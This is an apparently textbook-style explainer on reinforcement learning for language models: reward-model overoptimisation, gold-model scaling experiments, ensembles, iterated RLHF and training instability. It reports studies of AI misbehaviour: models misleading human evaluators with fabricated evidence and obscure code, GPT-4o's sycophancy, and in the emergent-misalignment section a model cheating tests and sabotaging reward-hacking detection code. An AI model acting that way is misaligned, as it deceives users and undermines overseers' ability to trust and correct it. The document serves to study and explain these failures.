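None of these rewards contains a human preference about how the model should behave. If the next comment in the forum thread is an insult, RLP rewards a thought such as "this user is losing patience and will probably be rude". The thought helps the model understand the thread, but the reward doesn't indicate that a polite reply would be better.

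### How much pretraining has to come first

Reinforcement Pre-Training started from a model that had already learned to reason from another model's solutions, and RLP started from extensively pretrained base models. An untrained model would produce no useful reasoning to reinforce.

A model may need much less pretraining than these had. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and tried reinforcement learning on copies saved along the way, rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on GSM8K from about 2 to 18 per cent. After 10 billion, it worked as well as SFT followed by reinforcement learning, when SFT had one worked solution per problem.

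These figures come from favourable conditions. About a fifth of the pretraining text was high-quality mathematics, and Bansal and colleagues report only the runs that worked. When reinforcement learning began after between 4 and 10 billion tokens of pretraining, some runs failed to improve at all, depending on the random seed. Reinforcement learning from these early copies was less effective on the harder MATH problems. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to pretraining increased the gains considerably, while quadrupling the model's size didn't. The number of problems the model could already solve in several attempts was a good predictor of its performance after reinforcement learning.

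Developers may not have to choose between SFT and reinforcement learning at each stage. When Bansal and colleagues averaged the updates from both at every step, the model solved more problems within 32 attempts than it did with either method alone or with SFT followed by reinforcement learning. In all these experiments, the reward came from checking the final answer, so they don't show how early in training a model could benefit from human preferences.

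### Could this replace RLHF?

Meta's method can start from random weights because the original suffixes and rewrites supply good text until the model can write its own. But it needs a capable judge from the first step, and even ordinary post-training may not produce one. Before further training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct picked an original suffix over a deliberately spoiled one only 45 to 56 per cent of the time, depending on the source of the text, which is about chance. It tended to prefer text that felt complete, which is a poor criterion when every suffix stops after 128 tokens. A model trained with that judge might have learned to end its text too early. A later section covers how policies exploit such mistakes.

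The researchers fixed this by training the judge on examples that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model had spoiled or labelled, without collecting new human comparisons. Judged pretraining therefore reuses the human feedback that went into earlier models, including any used for RLHF, so people still have to collect that feedback first. If preferences change, or the earlier labellers missed something, nothing in this process corrects the judge.

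Meta plans to have each generation of models judge the pretraining of the next. The experiments cover only one generation. The judges were also much larger than the model they trained, so the results are closer to a strong model teaching a weak one than to a model improving itself. No one yet knows whether a judge could train a model as capable as itself, or whether its mistakes would build up over several generations.

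Models trained this way still need post-training. The quality prompt is used to compare continuations of a passage, first on coherence and then on factual accuracy and writing quality. Few web passages contain a request from a six-year-old, so the model gets little practice at answering one. Judged pretraining could give RLHF a better starting point, but Tan and colleagues evaluated their models before any post-training, and much of an early advantage can disappear afterwards, as RLP's lead on the Nemotron model shows.

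## How optimising a learned reward goes wrong

A reward model can correctly rank almost every pair that labellers compared and still produce a bad policy. Reinforcement learning favours answers that the reward model overrates along with good ones, and the overrated answers matter more as training optimises the reward more strongly.

### How a rare mistake takes over

Suppose the reference model answers the moon-landing prompt well 10 per cent of the time. The reward model scores good answers 1 and ordinary bad answers 0. One answer in 10,000 effusively praises the child's question but never discusses the moon landing, and the reward model scores it 3. A labeller who read 300 answers would have a 3 per cent chance of seeing one, so the comparisons probably never corrected the score.

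The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each answer's probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$, so a smaller $\beta$ means stronger optimisation.

| $\beta$ | Good answers | Gushing answers | Average reward | KL divergence in nats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 10% | 0.01% | 0.10 | 0 |
| 1 | 23% | 0.2% | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 44% | 2.4% | 0.51 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 53% | 7.9% | 0.77 | 1.1 |
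| 0.3 | 47% | 37% | 1.59 | 3.5 |
| 0.2 | 4% | 95% | 2.91 | 8.7 |

The average reward rises from each row to the next, so a developer who watched only the reward would keep optimising. But the share of good answers peaks at a little over half and then collapses. Overoptimisation is this later stage, when the learned reward keeps rising while true quality falls. Without the gushing answers, $\beta = 0.2$ would have produced good answers 94 per cent of the time.

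Random error alone wouldn't do this. If the score is true quality $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed with mean zero, then the expected quality of an answer that scores $c$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X + Z = c] = c\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If the noise has a quarter of the variance of quality, 80 per cent of any gain in score is a gain in quality, so more reward always means more quality. Quality can fall only if the errors favour bad answers, as they do in the table, or get worse as the policy changes.

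A reward model's scores tend to become less accurate as the policy trains, because developers usually fit the reward model to answers from the SFT model, and the policy moves away from those. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that even unlimited comparisons of SFT answers wouldn't solve this. Training would find the reward model that best fits those answers, but unless the model can represent human preferences exactly, a different one would fit the later policy's answers better.

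### The gold reward experiments

Measuring overoptimisation with human labellers would take an enormous number of labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as a "gold" model and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised policies against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

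They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO, a widely used policy gradient algorithm, and no KL penalty. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, which keeps the answer with the highest proxy score out of $n$. The resulting shift in the distribution of answers has an exact formula. Let $q$ be the share of the policy's answers that a given answer outscores. The best of $n$ answers is $nq^{n-1}$ times as likely to be at position $q$ as a single answer is. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio, and $\log q$ averages $-1/n$ for the winner, so

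$$D_{\text{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The best of 1,000 answers is about 6 nats from the original policy, and the best of 60,000 about 10.

With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, and the gold score set to zero at the start, Gao and colleagues found that two simple curves fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

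Here $\beta$ is a fitted coefficient, not the weight of the KL penalty, and each curve has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ curve using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve can't be right close to the start, because its slope is infinite there.

The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-$n$,

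$$\alpha - 2\beta d = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R^* = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

(A caption in the paper gives $\alpha/2\beta$ as the maximum score, but that is the peak's position.) For reinforcement learning,

$$\alpha - \beta \log d - \beta = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R^* = \beta e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

Setting each curve to zero gives the point where the whole gain has disappeared. For best-of-$n$, this point is at twice the peak's $d$, or four times its KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, it is at $e$ times the peak's $d$, or about 7.4 times its KL divergence.

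Reinforcement learning also used far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ to get the same improvement, so equal divergence doesn't mean equal optimisation across the two methods. Some changes to a policy increase the divergence without affecting the proxy or gold score. The two methods looked much more alike when the researchers plotted the gold score against the proxy score, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

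These curves are averages over many prompts, and results for single prompts are less regular. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a description of a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole, and its gold score was 0.55. The gold model only stands in for human judgement, and here it gave the pothole answer a higher score than "A sponge".

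### Larger reward models and more comparisons

Larger proxies gave higher peaks. In the reinforcement learning curves, $\alpha$ hardly depended on the proxy's size, while $\beta$ fell steadily as the proxy grew. Small changes in $\beta$ have a large effect on the peak because $\beta$ is in an exponent. With made-up values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the peak is 1.36 high and occurs at 7.4 nats. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.4 raises the peak to 1.79 and moves it to 20 nats.

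More comparisons also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation, though the trend was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. One pass through 8,000 different comparisons helped, but four passes through the same 2,000 didn't. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less, but its score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

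Other researchers have since reproduced the rise and fall with different models. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found it with a 1.3-billion-parameter proxy and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model from Meta's OPT family. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compared three kinds of reward model by best-of-$n$ sampling. The answers picked by the standard Bradley-Terry model had the highest proxy scores of the three and the lowest gold scores. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the pattern as consistent across model sizes and training methods, including DPO, which a later section covers.

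How many comparisons it takes to support a given amount of optimisation was unclear until recently. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive two limits on the gain in true reward. They assume that the rewards of the reference model's answers are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. For a KL divergence of $K$ and any positive number $t$, a standard inequality then gives

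$$\text{gain} \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

The right side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, which is why the square root of the KL divergence is a natural measure of distance. The second limit comes from the labels. $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ answers, and picking the best of that many draws from a normal distribution gains at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log 2M}$. The smaller limit applies, so the amount of optimisation the data can support grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Ten times as many comparisons support about 2.3 more nats of KL divergence.

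The proof assumes that every answer's reward is independent, so comparing two answers gives no information about any others. Real reward models generalise, so the support for the formula comes mostly from the experiments. Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and measured the highest gold score each proxy reached with best-of-$n$. For the smallest proxy, as the number of comparisons $M$ rose from 600 to 300,000, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in these peak scores. A line in $\log M$ explained 99.0 per cent, while lines in $\sqrt{M}$ and $M$ explained only 80 and 57 per cent. When the labels were noisy, $\log M$ fitted the smallest proxy's peaks slightly better than $\sqrt{\log M}$.

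Adding more comparisons clearly gives diminishing returns, but the exact formula is less certain. Each prompt had 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. Some of the improvement must therefore come from seeing more kinds of prompt. The experiment also selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy.

### What a KL penalty can and can't do

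A KL penalty is the standard defence, but in experiments by Gao and colleagues, policies at the same KL divergence had about the same gold score whatever the penalty, so its effect was like stopping training early. They warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Early stopping requires knowing when to stop. Researchers can watch the gold score in a gold experiment, but in real RLHF, developers have to ask people to judge the current policy's answers or use other tests that the reward model doesn't influence.

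The penalty can also hurt performance. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the gold experiments with open models and deliberately flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. With a single reward model, eliminating overoptimisation took a penalty weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the policy's final gold score.

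In theory, a KL penalty can fail completely. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) is named after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The paper treats the learned reward as true utility plus an error and analyses how likely very large errors are. A heavy-tailed distribution, such as that of the size of financial losses, is one where the chance of exceeding $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows.

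If the errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can raise its average reward by any amount while staying as close as it likes to the reference model. It does this by giving answers with errors above some huge threshold $t$ a total probability of $c/t$. Each of these adds at least $t$ to the reward, so the average rises by about $c$ or more. If $\bar F(t)$ is the probability that the reference model gave these answers, the cost is roughly

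$$D_{\text{KL}} \approx \frac{c}{t} \log \frac{c/t}{\bar F(t)}$$

With heavy tails, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the KL divergence needed for a given gain in reward goes to zero as the threshold rises. Suppose the chance of an error above $t$ is $1/t^3$. Moving a probability of 0.001 to errors above 1,000 adds at least 1 to the average reward and adds only about 0.013 nats of divergence. If the errors were normal with a standard deviation of 1, the same gain would require at least half a nat, according to the inequality above. In the heavy-tailed case, the policy is almost identical to the reference model, so its answers are on average no more useful, but its average reward can be arbitrarily high.

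By contrast, if utility and error are independent and both light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, the best policy's true utility grows without limit as the penalty weakens.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with about 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found their scores mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for strings of tokens that the larger model overrated. The best one scored only 1.9 points above the average for ordinary answers, and it was so improbable that producing it 1 per cent of the time would require over 13 nats of KL divergence from the original model. They didn't search every possible string, and future reward models could have heavier tails. Bounding the reward rules the problem out, but can create another error if the true stakes are unlimited. Capping a trading program's rewards, for instance, would remove its incentive to avoid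 enormous losses.

Gao and colleagues observed overoptimisation, which in theory shouldn't happen if errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues think the likely reason is that error and utility aren't independent. The answers that the reward model overrates most are often bad ones, like the gushing answers in the table.

### Asking several reward models

An error specific to one reward model is less likely to appear in another. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same comparisons, each with different random starting weights for the final layer and the data in a different order. They combined the five scores by taking the mean, taking the lowest, or subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean.

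Suppose all five score a good moon-landing answer about 1, and score the gushing answer 3, 1.1, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. The gushing answer still wins on the mean, which is 1.1. Using the lowest score, 0.2, or the mean minus half the variance, 0.6, would pick the good answer instead.

In best-of-$n$ sampling with up to 12,500 answers, both cautious rules prevented overoptimisation, but averaging the rewards did not when the labels were noisy. Ensembles raised the final gold score above that of the average single reward model by about 30 per cent with clean labels and 75 per cent with noisy ones. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation, and adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 removed the rest without noticeably reducing quality. A single reward model needed a weight 20 times as large.

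Running five reward models takes more compute than running one. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* reduces this compute by sharing one network among three final layers, and reports gold scores similar to those of three separate models.

Ensembles can catch only the errors on which their members disagree. All five models learned from the same labels and started from the same pretrained network. If that network or the labellers favoured long answers, all five probably would too.

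### Fresh comparisons, or better use of old ones

A more direct remedy is to ask labellers about the answers the policy gives now. Developers can train for a while, collect comparisons of the new answers, fit a new reward model and train again. Gao and colleagues estimated from their formula that splitting the distance $d$ equally among $k$ rounds raises the final gold score by $\beta d \log k$ over a single round, so going from two rounds to four adds only as much as going from one to two.

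In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested four rounds of RLHF with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, a small policy and 1,000 new comparisons per round. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergences, although some overoptimisation remained. Most methods improved little after the third round.

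Training each reward model on all the comparisons so far worked best, but it also gave the later models up to four times as much data. A reward model trained on only the latest 1,000 comparisons still did much better than the first round's model, so fresh answers must have helped independently of the extra data.

Starting each round's policy from the SFT model gave the most reliable results. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous round's policy instead, overoptimised policies were hard to correct. With the simplest version, the average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. The policy's answers had become less varied, so there was less to select from even with better reward models.

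Ackermann and colleagues try to get some of the same benefit without new labels. Their method refits the reward model to the old comparisons but gives more weight to pairs that the current policy is likely to write:

$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_1 \mid x)\, \pi_{\text{new}}(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_1 \mid x)\, \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_2 \mid x)}$$

On average, the weighted loss equals the loss on fresh pairs from the current policy. Training then continues with the refitted reward model, and the KL penalty measures distance from the latest policy instead of the SFT model.

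With a 1-billion-parameter model writing summaries, this raised the win rate against reference summaries from 62.9 per cent with PPO to 73.6 per cent, as scored by a gold reward model. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, it raised the rate from 80.5 to 89.6 per cent. The gains on chatbot instructions were smaller, at about 3 points for each model.

The new weights may not account for most of the improvement. In a single run of each version, PPO won 59.6 per cent of comparisons and the full method won 71.7 per cent. Moving the reference for the KL penalty while keeping the original reward model gave 67.5 per cent, about two-thirds of the gain. Raw weights vary enormously for long answers, so the researchers also raised them to the power of 0.001, which turns a ratio of a million into 1.014. Refitting the reward model with weights this close to equal probably doesn't fully correct it for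 the new policy. Loosening the ordinary KL penalty didn't match the full method, though, so moving the reference seems to do something that a weaker penalty can't.

### When people reward the wrong answer

The gold experiments measure only the gap between the reward model and whoever supplies the labels. Gao and colleagues note that their design can't measure a second gap, between the labels and what people really want. More comparisons, ensembles and refitting all bring the reward model closer to the labels, so they also make it reproduce any mistakes in the labels more faithfully.

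Length bias can come from either gap. Stiennon and colleagues' reward model valued length more than its labellers did, and some judges also like long answers more than they should. Optimisation makes either error worse. Gao and colleagues saw policies in other InstructGPT experiments write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones. In a 2023 experiment by Singhal and colleagues, a policy trained on a reward model of StackExchange votes wrote longer but worse answers. One remedy is to train the reward model to separate length from quality. Long-windedness is easy to notice. Lambert lists it, along with sycophancy and rigidity, as a sign of too much RLHF that can appear even when no measurement shows reward hacking (gaining reward in ways the designers didn't want).

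Optimising a learned reward does more harm when the people checking the answers can't see the problem. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish the reward used in training from the approval of a human evaluator and from the oracle reward, which is whether the answer is correct. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on two tasks where they could check correctness. In one, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer and ten minutes to judge each program, and they earned more for correct judgements.

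| Task and training reward | Change in human approval | Evaluators' error rate before | Evaluators' error rate after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% |

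Correctness barely changed in any of the three. In the first row, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41.0 to 65.1 per cent.

The trained models made up or selectively quoted evidence for wrong answers, and wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the simple tests evaluators tended to try. Nobody had rewarded deception as such. On the question-answering task, the reward models had learned to give high scores to arguments that people found convincing, and the policy learned to produce them.

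A three-minute limit is too short for reading 5,000 tokens carefully, and the evaluators might have caught more errors with more time. But many labellers also work quickly, and the same difficulty arises whenever a task is too hard for its judge. In the programming task, the training reward was a stand-in for human judgement, chosen because evaluators typically wrote only two or three simple tests. Its correlation with their verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between different evaluators' verdicts and higher than the 0.49 between their verdicts and true correctness.

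Wen and colleagues also tried a detection method based on a model's hidden states. The method had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did no better than chance on Wen and colleagues' models. The experiment didn't test the obvious remedies, which are to give evaluators more time, better tools or help from other models.

### The GPT-4o update

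This kind of problem reached the public on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believed that this reward and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. This was an early assessment and not a controlled experiment, so it doesn't establish how much the ratings contributed.

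Before the release, automated evaluations looked good, and in a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model anyway. A trial that measures whether users like a model can't easily detect when they like it for a bad reason. OpenAI said afterwards that it would block launches over concerns about behaviour even when such trials look good.

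### When reward hacking spreads

In the earlier cases, the harm was confined to the behaviour that the faulty reward favoured. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, November 2025) reported that the harm can spread to other behaviour. The researchers used programming tasks rewarded by automatic tests, not human preferences. They first gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat these tests, such as making a program exit early with a signal that counts as success. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew were vulnerable to cheating.

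The model learned to cheat, as expected. At about the same point in training, it began to misbehave in ways that no reward had encouraged. When asked to help with code for detecting reward hacking, for example, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time. Ordinary RLHF then made it behave well in chat-like conversations, but it still misbehaved on more complex tasks where it acted on its own. Because the researchers had taught the model about the cheats and picked tasks where cheating was possible, the result doesn't show how often normal training would lead to such misbehaviour.

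The researchers could prevent the wider misbehaviour by stopping the model from cheating or by making the RLHF training more varied. Telling the model in its training prompt that cheating was acceptable on these tasks also reduced the wider misbehaviour, by 75 to 90 per cent. Their explanation is that the model had learned from its pretraining text to associate cheating with other bad conduct, and that permission breaks the association. The new prompt didn't fix the reward, and the model still cheated more than 99 per cent of the time.

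## Why reinforcement learning updates become unstable

Reinforcement learning can go wrong even when the reward is correct. Pretraining uses fixed data with a target at every token, so an update that makes the model worse doesn't change the next batch, and training on that batch corrects the model. The loss sometimes spikes during pretraining, but it often recovers. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates its own training data. If an update makes it ramble, the next batch is full of rambling answers, and if they all fail, the rewards contain no information about how to recover.

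*Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes training collapses at Alibaba that were often irreversible. Returning to an earlier copy of the model didn't help, even with new settings or different prompts, which suggests the damage had begun before it was visible.

Most of the evidence comes from mathematics problems with verifiable rewards. Whether it applies to RLHF depends on the cause of the instability.

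### PPO and GRPO

To get more out of each batch of rollouts, training programs usually split it into parts and update the policy after each part. After the first update, the remaining rollouts come from a slightly older policy. PPO corrects for this with the importance ratio, which is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote it:

$$w_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

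It then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t \min\big(w_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(w_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)\right]$$

where $A_t$ is the token's advantage, $|y|$ is the answer's length and $\varepsilon$ is usually 0.2. The clip function keeps the ratio between 0.8 and 1.2.

Suppose the old policy gave "rocket" a probability of 0.10 and the answer did better than expected. The updates can raise that probability to 0.12, but beyond that the objective is flat and the token contributes no gradient. If the answer did worse than expected, the push to lower the probability stops at 0.08. The limit doesn't apply when the probability has moved in the wrong direction. If other updates have raised the probability of a bad token from 0.10 to 0.30, its ratio is 3, and the push against it is three times as strong.

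PPO gets its advantages from a value model, a second network that predicts the reward. GRPO has no value model. It samples a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt and compares their rewards:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

Every token in answer $i$ gets the advantage $A_i$. The table shows some groups of eight.

| Rewards in the group | Standard deviation | Advantage of better answers | Advantage of worse answers |
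| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 passes, 4 fails | 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 2 passes, 6 fails | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 1 pass, 7 fails | 0.33 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 8 passes or 8 fails | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 score 1.001, 6 score 1.000 | 0.0004 | +1.73 | −0.58 |

When all eight rewards are equal, every advantage is zero (a tiny constant added to the denominator prevents division by zero), and the reward contributes no gradient. Such ties are very common with pass/fail rewards, but a reward model's scores almost never tie exactly.

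RLHF has the opposite problem, shown in the last row. If a reward model scores eight moon-landing answers almost equally, dividing by the standard deviation makes a difference of 0.001 count as much as the difference between a pass and a fail. Some versions of GRPO therefore subtract the mean without dividing. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) found similar results from dividing by the group's standard deviation, dividing by the whole batch's, and not dividing at all. But it used pass-or-fail rewards and groups of 16, where the standard deviation is either zero or at least 0.24, so the comparison doesn't test what happens when rewards are nearly equal.

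### Noisy batches

As a policy improves, it solves more of its training problems on every attempt, and the groups of answers to those problems stop contributing to the gradient. The gradient then depends on fewer prompts and becomes noisier. *DAPO* (2025), an openly documented recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, addresses this by sampling more prompts until the batch is filled with groups that contain both correct and incorrect answers. This raised the accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on AIME competition problems from 42 to 50 per cent. It was the last of several cumulative changes, so the gain might have been different if they had been added in another order.

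*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out a drawback of discarding uniform groups. Hard prompts rarely produce a mixed group, so training concentrates on problems of medium difficulty. With 16 answers per prompt, a problem the policy solves 2 per cent of the time produces a mixed group only 28 per cent of the time, while one it solves half the time almost always does.

Some of the noise comes from the reward. Training programs cut off answers that exceed a maximum length, and many count them as failures even if the reasoning was sound. Ignoring these answers raised DAPO's score from 30 to 36 per cent.

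Larger batches also average out more of the noise. Khatri and colleagues found that small batches looked better early in training but ended up worse. Using 2,048 prompts per batch helped stabilise their largest run. Averaging also reduces random errors in learned rewards, but it does not remove the reward model's consistent mistakes.

### Scores that hardly differ

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) study learned rewards directly in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* They define reward variance as the variance of a reward model's scores over the policy's answers to a prompt. The variance is low if the policy's likely answers all get nearly the same score.

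Low variance makes learning slow because the policy gradient is the covariance between the reward and $\nabla \log \pi$, and a reward that barely varies can't have a large covariance with anything. Razin and colleagues prove that the gradient can't grow quickly from this low starting point either. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

$$\left(\text{average reward variance}\right)^{-1/3}$$

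so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times as long. The limit applies however accurately the reward model ranks answers, since accuracy depends only on their order.

To test this, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with several rewards. A strong reward model replaced human preferences as the ground truth. They trained five weaker reward models on comparisons labelled by the strong one, varying the share of comparisons that came from the policy's own answers. They also built a reward that ranked every pair correctly but squeezed the scores closer together.

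| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward model trained only on the policy's answers | 0.63 | 66% |
| Reward model trained only on existing answers | 0.31 | 59% |
| Ground truth | 0.26 | 100% |
| Ground truth with squeezed scores | 0.11 | 100% |

The squeezed reward improved the policy much more slowly than the less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on one of the less accurate models raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward did. Over longer runs, this advantage disappeared as the policy began to exploit the model's errors.

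Across the five trained reward models and the squeezed reward, variance correlated strongly with the gain in true reward after one pass (0.83), while accuracy on the policy's own answers did not (−0.28). An average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation (0.94). These correlations come from only six rewards, one of which the researchers designed to have low variance.

Variance also depends on the policy, so a reward model that separates one policy's answers well may hardly separate another's. This may partly explain why benchmark scores predicted Malik and colleagues' reinforcement learning results so poorly. The table suggests that training the reward model on the policy's own answers helps. But the model trained only on those answers judged 63 per cent of pairs from the existing dataset correctly, compared with 76 per cent for the model trained on that dataset.

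GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, which would make the updates larger again but also enlarges random errors in the scores by the same factor. A reward model with low variance may therefore cause slow learning in an algorithm without this division and noisy learning in GRPO.

### Errors in the value model

PPO's value model estimates the final reward from the text so far. Writing $V(s_t)$ for its estimate just before token $t$, the usual formula for the advantage is

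$$A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Here $r_t$ is zero until the answer is complete, $\gamma$ discounts later rewards, and $\lambda$ sets how much the advantage estimate relies on the value model. If $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ are both 1, the intermediate value estimates cancel and the advantage is the final reward minus $V(s_t)$. An error in $V(s_t)$ then adds noise to the gradient but doesn't change its average, because $V(s_t)$ acts only as a baseline.

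With $\lambda = 0$, the advantage of every token except the last is the change in the value model's estimate. Suppose the estimate rises from 0.5 to 0.7 whenever an answer opens with "Great question!", although the opening makes no difference to the reward. The opening then gets an advantage of 0.2 whether the answer succeeds or fails. More rollouts don't remove this error unless the value model improves. Values of $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 give some of this error and some of the noise that comes with $\lambda = 1$.

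Zheng and colleagues argue that a reliable value model is hard to train, especially for long answers and complex tasks, though they don't measure its errors. The value model is also usually about as large as the policy, so it takes a lot of memory. GRPO avoids both problems, but it has to sample several answers to each prompt, and it gives every sentence in an answer the same advantage, whether the sentence is good or bad. The trade-off should be much the same for RLHF, where the value model predicts a reward model's score instead of a pass or fail.

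### Entropy collapse

A policy with high entropy spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. During reinforcement learning, entropy often falls quickly towards zero. The policy then gives nearly the same answer each time it sees a prompt, so it stops finding better ones and more of its groups of sampled answers have equal rewards.

In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured this fall in eleven open models trained without a KL penalty. After 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, entropy had fallen by 73 per cent and the models had made 76 per cent of their eventual gain, Cui and colleagues found. They fitted the relationship between performance $R$ and entropy $H$ with

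$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants for each model. Performance can't exceed $b - a$, the value at zero entropy. When $H$ is small, the curve is nearly a straight line, so each further drop in entropy gives about the same gain until none is left. The formula describes runs in which nobody tried to preserve entropy, and the ceiling may not apply to others.

Changes in the logits, the raw scores behind the token probabilities, determine how entropy changes. To a first approximation,

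$$\Delta H \approx -\text{Cov}_{v \sim \pi}\left(\log \pi(v),\ \Delta z_v\right)$$

where $\Delta z_v$ is the change in the logit of token $v$. Raising the logits of tokens that are already probable lowers entropy, and raising those of improbable tokens increases it. Suppose there are two possible tokens, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and an entropy of 0.33 nats. Adding 0.5 to the likelier token's logit reduces the entropy to 0.24, while adding 0.5 to the other's raises it to 0.43. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance stayed mostly positive throughout training, which explains the steady fall. A capable model's confident choices are often right, so they tend to be the ones that the rewards reinforce.

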